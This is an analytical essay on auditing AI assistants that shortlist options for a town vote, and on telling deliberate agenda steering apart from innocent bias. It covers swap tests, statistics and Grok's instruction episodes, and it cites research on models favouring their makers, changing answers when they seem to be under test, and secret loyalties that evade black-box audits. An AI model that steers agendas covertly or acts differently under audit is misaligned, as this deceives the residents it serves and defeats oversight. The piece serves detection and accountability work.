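The most direct test for a missing option is to change who stands to gain and keep everything else the same. In the town, an auditor could swap the numbers in the 300 comments, so that 120 people ask for a park and 40 ask for the school. The auditor would then run the assistant many times on both versions and count how often the option with 120 supporters makes the list.

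Suppose the park appears in 95 out of 100 lists when it has 120 supporters, but the school appears in only 35 out of 100 when it has the same number. The assistant is treating the two options differently, by 60 percentage points. The auditor can measure this gap without deciding what the ideal list is, because the assistant's behaviour in one version serves as the baseline for the other.

A difference in treatment may still have a good reason. Reopening a school requires teachers, and the assistant may have information that the town can't hire any. To separate this from slant, the auditor would have to include the same information about cost and staffing in the comments for both options, and at some point the edited comments would no longer resemble what residents write. Swaps are easier to construct when only a name changes. If two companies offer the same price and terms for the site, the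 assistant should describe the offers the same way when the companies' names are swapped.

The number of runs also matters. If the assistant omits the school 65% of the time, the clerk can't detect the pattern from a single list, because an assistant that omits it 5% of the time could also produce a list without it.

### Approximating neutrality

Jillian Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no AI system can be completely neutral, since its developers must make choices about data, design and wording. They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. Within a single answer, for example, a system can refuse, avoid taking a direct position, set out the range of reasonable views, or be open about a bias. Other methods apply to a whole system, such as treating all political views by the same rule. One applies to the market, where systems with different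 leanings could balance one another.

These approximations can conflict. The Dutch authority wanted chatbots to refuse to give voting advice. A refusal can't favour a party, but it leaves the voter without help, and she may not have time to find it elsewhere. Describing the range of views would help her more, but somebody has to decide which of the 27 parties to include. Competing systems can't balance one another when they make the same mistakes, as the chatbots did in the Dutch test.

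For the town's ballot, openness about the answer would help most, if it covered omissions. The clerk could require the assistant to list, under its three options, every other proposal in the comments, how many people made it, and why it was left off. A resident could then see the school listed with its 120 supporters. Because the assistant would also write this list, the clerk would still need to check some of the counts against the comments by hand.

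## What signs deliberate steering would leave

Suppose the clerk kept the comments and the assistant's drafts, and the council now accepts that the school belonged on the ballot. The residents would still want to know whether somebody, or the model itself, was trying to keep it off. A careless assistant could have produced the same list, so evidence of intent has to come from patterns that deliberate steering would produce and an ordinary fault usually wouldn't.

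| Sign | Records it takes | Innocent explanation | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options that people raised vanish from the list | The original comments and every draft | Too little room, or a fair judgement that few people wanted them | Apply a rule fixed beforehand, and see whether equally popular options on other subjects vanish too |
| Omissions favour the same party in unrelated groups | Lists from many groups, and who gained from each | A habit, such as caution about change | Look for cases where the habit would hurt that party |
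| Results change when the beneficiary's name changes | Repeated runs on paired versions | Associations learned from training text | Swap meaningless details as well, and change the name the model goes by |
| A late new issue splits the leading side | A dated record of the discussion, and opinions on both issues | Somebody asked about it, or it matters | Replay the discussion with the other side in the lead |
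| The outcome depends on an order the system chose | The order, and members' full rankings | The system kept the order in which it read the comments | Shuffle the comments, redraw the order at random and recount |
| Behaviour differs when the system appears to be under test | Identical requests from testers and ordinary users | The model adapts to whoever seems to be asking | Vary the stated asker and see whether the answers follow |

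### Missing options and repeated beneficiaries

AI summaries can leave out options without any deliberate steering, because they tend to neglect unusual views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 1,000 opinions about tariffs and 1,000 about how AI changes people's lives. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary captured each opinion, from 0 to 1. Opinions from people who thought most Americans disagreed with them scored up to 0.08 lower than the rest on tariffs, and about 0.02 lower on AI. In a control test, randomly chosen groups differed from everyone else by at most 0.002. The scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters, but the gap appeared for all 18 models.

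The loss of a proposal that five people made is weak evidence of steering, while the loss of the most popular proposal is much stronger evidence. To distinguish these cases, an auditor can use a rule called justified representation, which *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) discusses. Under this rule, if a list has room for three options and at least a third of the participants support the same option, at least one of those supporters must support something on the list.

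In the invented town, 120 of the 300 comments support the school. That is more than a third, so a list without the school breaks the rule, assuming its supporters wanted none of the other options. If the council counts the parents' identical letters as one comment, the school has 31 of 211 comments, well under a third, and the rule doesn't require the list to include it.

An AI that was deliberately steering could easily satisfy this rule. In a list of seven opinions, including two very popular ones might be enough, which would leave it free to choose the other five. In the town example, any list that included the school would pass, so the assistant could still have left out the offices.

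Omissions that help the same property company in town after town look more suspicious, but a habit can produce them too. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) had nine models vote on 48 Swiss referendums. Two of them voted no on 83–94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. A model like that would help whoever benefits from the status quo, so an auditor who looked only at planning disputes might conclude that it deliberately favored landowners. The auditor would need to find disputes in which the landowners wanted change. If the model still sided with them, a preference for the status quo couldn't explain it.

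In the same experiment, the language of the question changed the answers of Mistral's and Meta's models on 42–50% of the votes. Towns in different language regions could therefore get different lists from the same assistant even if nobody targeted them.

### Swapped names

Swapping the beneficiary's name is the most specific test, but some favouritism comes from the model's assumed identity. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments in which models matched names to positive and negative words, or judged job candidates and products. GPT-4o sided with OpenAI over Google on 98% of the word-matching items when told it was ChatGPT, and on 10% when told it was the rival model. Models also preferred a made-up company when told they were its made-up model.

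The preference affected practical judgements as well. When models rated job applicants, security software and a medical chatbot, they significantly favoured the option connected with their assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests, often by less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Instructing the models to be neutral hardly reduced this preference.

If an assistant favours its maker's products, the auditor should give it another company's name and run the test again. If it then favours that company instead, the result needs no hidden plan to explain it, since providers routinely tell their models what they are called. It is harder to find an innocent explanation if the assistant keeps favouring the same company, or favours a property firm with no connection to the model. Even if the favouritism was unintended, a developer that knew about it and left it in place would still bear some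 responsibility.

Auditors also need to compare small differences in a model's answers with the differences that irrelevant details produce. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) gave models fact-checking tasks in which the same person posted the same claim and only the job changed, for example from line cook to accountant. They also varied star signs and favourite colours, which can't affect whether a claim is true. Training changed some models' responses to a favourite-colour emoji about as much as their responses to jobs. An auditor who had swapped only the jobs could have mistaken ordinary drift for class bias.

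### New issues, voting orders and tests

An assistant that mentions traffic just as the school's supporters are about to win may be trying to split them, or it may be answering a resident who asked about the roads. The comments and a dated transcript would show who raised traffic first. If the assistant did, the auditor can replay the discussion with the sale ahead instead, which can't be done with a human chair's meeting. An assistant that raised traffic because it matters to the town should raise it again, while one that was helping the sale would have a reason to keep quiet.

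The order of votes affects the outcome only in some cases, so an auditor first has to know how members ranked all the options, which ordinary ballots don't record. When three options form a majority cycle and members vote sincerely, the option that enters last wins. A random order puts any given option last a third of the time, so it would put a given party's option last in at least eight of ten such votes only about once in 300 cases. But few groups will ever have ten majority cycles to examine.

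An assistant might also just repeat the order in which it read the comments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* lists order bias in its introduction as one of the faults it found, but reports no meaningful sensitivity to order in its main analysis. Shuffling the comments would show whether a particular assistant is affected by their order.

A system that steered on purpose and hid it would presumably treat testers and ordinary users differently. But models also change their answers for different askers without any secret aim. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models standard political questionnaires and varied only what the asker said about themselves.

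| Stated asker | Share of partisan questions answered more like Democrats than Republicans |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Announcing an academic audit changed the first row by at most 5 percentage points. One likely reason is that the models already took the anonymous asker for a researcher. When Törnberg and Schimmel had them describe who was probably asking, 94% of the answers named a researcher, a pollster or an academic, often citing the multiple-choice format. Models' accounts of their own reasoning aren't always reliable, but an auditor who compares an announced test with an unannounced questionnaire may be comparing two prompts that both look like tests. A request copied from a real clerk's session would be a better comparison.

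The direction of the differences also helps distinguish steering from accommodation, which moves a model's answers towards each asker. Steering would push progressive and conservative users the same way.

A difference between a model's behavior in tests and in ordinary use sometimes has a mundane cause. GPT-4o strongly preferred its own name on the public website, but the preference disappeared when Lehr and colleagues used the programming interface, as most researchers do. This is probably because the website's hidden instructions give the model information about what it is, which the interface doesn't provide.

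### How many decisions an auditor needs

All the figures in this example are invented. An assistant drafts options for decisions in which a property company's proposal would win half the time if the drafts were even-handed. The assistant's slant raises this to 55%. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the tilt (80% power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (the 5% level). The number of independent decisions she needs is

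n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.5)² ≈ 783

where 1.96 and 0.842 are the standard statistical values for the 5% level and 80% power. Larger tilts take far fewer decisions.

| Share of decisions the company wins | Independent decisions needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |

A council that makes 20 such decisions a year would need 39 years of its own records to detect the 55% tilt, and would probably have replaced the assistant several times by then. A provider that serves 500 such councils would have enough decisions in its logs after about four weeks.

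The decisions also have to be independent. If they come in batches of ten from neighbouring towns, and results within a batch have a correlation of 0.1, the auditor needs 1.9 times as many decisions, or nearly 1,500. She also has to justify treating 50% as the even-handed rate, which is the baseline problem again.

A swap test on the council's own comments avoids part of this difficulty, but it can't show that the assistant favours property companies elsewhere. Even a swap test needs many requests to detect very small differences. AlDahoul and Zaki sent 36,000 requests to each of seven commercial models and found gaps below one point on a 100-point scale. None of the models' responses showed more doubt about people in lower-status jobs, and Claude Haiku 4.5's showed slightly less.

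### How far a sign should raise suspicion

Finding a slant doesn't make deliberate steering likely if most innocent systems are slanted too. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5% of assistants steer on purpose. A general slant, such as a preference for large parties or cautious options, appears in 90% of the deliberate cases and 60% of the innocent ones. A slant towards a particular beneficiary appears in 60% of the deliberate cases and 3% of the innocent ones.

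| Finding | Deliberate systems that show it | Innocent systems that show it | Chance that the steering is deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General slant | 45 of 50 | 570 of 950 | 7% |
| Slant towards one beneficiary | 30 of 50 | about 29 of 950 | 51% |

Finding a general slant raises the probability of deliberate steering from 5% to only about 7%, because the slant is nearly as common in systems that aren't deliberately steered. Finding a beneficiary-specific slant raises it to about 51%. That would justify opening the company's records, but an accusation would still have about an even chance of being wrong. A clean result on the test for beneficiary-specific slant would lower the probability to about 2%, since 20 of the 50 deliberately steered systems would also pass.

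The 51% depends heavily on unsteered systems showing the same favouritism only 3% of the time. If they showed it 30% of the time, the probability of deliberate steering would be less than 10%. The higher rate may be more accurate when the beneficiary is the model's own developer, because Lehr and colleagues found strong self-preference in all eight models they tested. The test is much more informative when the beneficiary is a property company, a candidate or some other outsider that the model has no ordinary reason to favour.

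An auditor who finds both a general slant and favouritism towards one beneficiary can't count them as two separate pieces of evidence, because a system that favours one beneficiary is bound to look slanted in general.

### Why a proven slant may not identify a culprit

Answers alone may not show whether a slant comes from the model, the developer, the operator or the data. Camargo calls this the attribution problem. His proof covers the step at which a system picks its words, but he argues that the same ambiguity affects hidden instructions, the documents a system looks up and the model's training.

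Auditors can narrow down the cause of a slant by changing one component at a time. If the slant disappears when the same model runs in another company's product, the operator's settings are the likely cause. If it appears in every product built on the model, the developer's training is more likely. If models from several developers share it, the best guess is the text they all learned from. These tests don't establish intent, because an operator can write a bad instruction by mistake.

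Full access to a model's history helps, but it may not be enough to explain a change in the model's behavior. AlDahoul and Zaki could compare some models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Of two assistants built from the same Llama model, the one Meta trained didn't become more doubtful of people in lower-status jobs, but the one trained with an open recipe called Tülu 3 did, by less than a percentage point. In another model trained with a version of that recipe, they traced the change to the step where the model learns from example conversations. They searched all 866,138 of those conversations and found no group that explained it. The cause was probably spread thinly over the data, which makes a deliberate plant unlikely but also means there are no obvious examples to remove. They couldn't attribute anything to training in the commercial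 models, whose earlier versions aren't public.

xAI's chatbot shows how much the causes can vary within one company. In February 2025, Grok 3 revealed that it had instructions not to mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump when users asked who spread misinformation, and TheWrap's *Grok Walks Back Talk That Elon Musk Is No. 1 Misinformation Spreader* reports that an xAI engineer seemed to acknowledge this. xAI's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee, according to Fortune (2025). That July, as the headline of Fortune's *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025) puts it, the complaint followed a change by xAI itself, which had told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased.

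Days later, Grok 4 was found consulting Musk's views. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, got it to print its instructions and found nothing telling it to do this. Asking Grok whom "one" should support in a conflict, instead of whom it supported, could produce a very different answer. xAI then added an instruction to answer from independent analysis. Within six months, answers that suited xAI's owner had come from an instruction blamed on one employee, an instruction the company adopted and, if xAI's account is right, an inference the model drew from knowing who had made it.

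The timing of a change in an AI's answers can suggest that the company behind it caused the change, even when the mechanism is unknown. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* describes a New York Times analysis of thousands of Grok's answers. When Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. By the next morning Grok was naming low fertility, one of Musk's regular themes. Developers update their products constantly, so an auditor would normally need a dated list of changes to rule out coincidence, but in this case Musk had announced the change himself.

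To keep such a list accurate, Camargo proposes that the provider publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, its instructions and its settings, and sign a log entry whenever any of them changes. An auditor could then confirm that the system she tested in March was the one the clerk used in April, without seeing the company's secrets. The fingerprint wouldn't show whether the settings were fair, so someone with authority to read them would still have to judge that.

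### Whether agenda steering is harder to detect than persuasion

Steering is harder for readers to detect, because a ballot doesn't show what is missing from it. A resident who reads an argument for the sale can at least answer it, even if she doesn't know who paid for it.

An auditor with only one document can tell little more than its reader can. If she also has the comments and can rerun the assistant, she can count omissions quickly and cheaply. To measure how much a memo persuades people, she would have to recruit participants and compare their opinions before and after reading it. With good records, agenda steering may therefore be easier to measure than persuasion, although intent is hard to prove in both cases.

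Questioning a model without such records is much less promising. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that narrow secret loyalties were hard to detect from outside, though inspecting the training data worked better.

The developer has the best evidence of steering. A clerk who asks for a short list usually pastes in the comments, so the developer's logs contain both the comments and the list, for far more councils than any auditor could visit. The developer can also read the hidden instructions, search the training data and compare earlier versions of the model. If the model is misaligned, or an outsider has tampered with it, the developer is most likely to find out. If the developer itself is steering, it has the same evidence and a strong reason to keep it private. An executive acting alone runs a greater risk of being caught, because colleagues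 on another team may be able to read the logs.

An outside auditor could do the same work with access to the logs, but the logs contain what residents wrote about their neighbours and children, and the council may have promised to keep that confidential. Most of the checks don't require the text. For each decision, the provider could give the auditor the number of comments in favour of each option, whether the option made the list, and who stood to gain from it.
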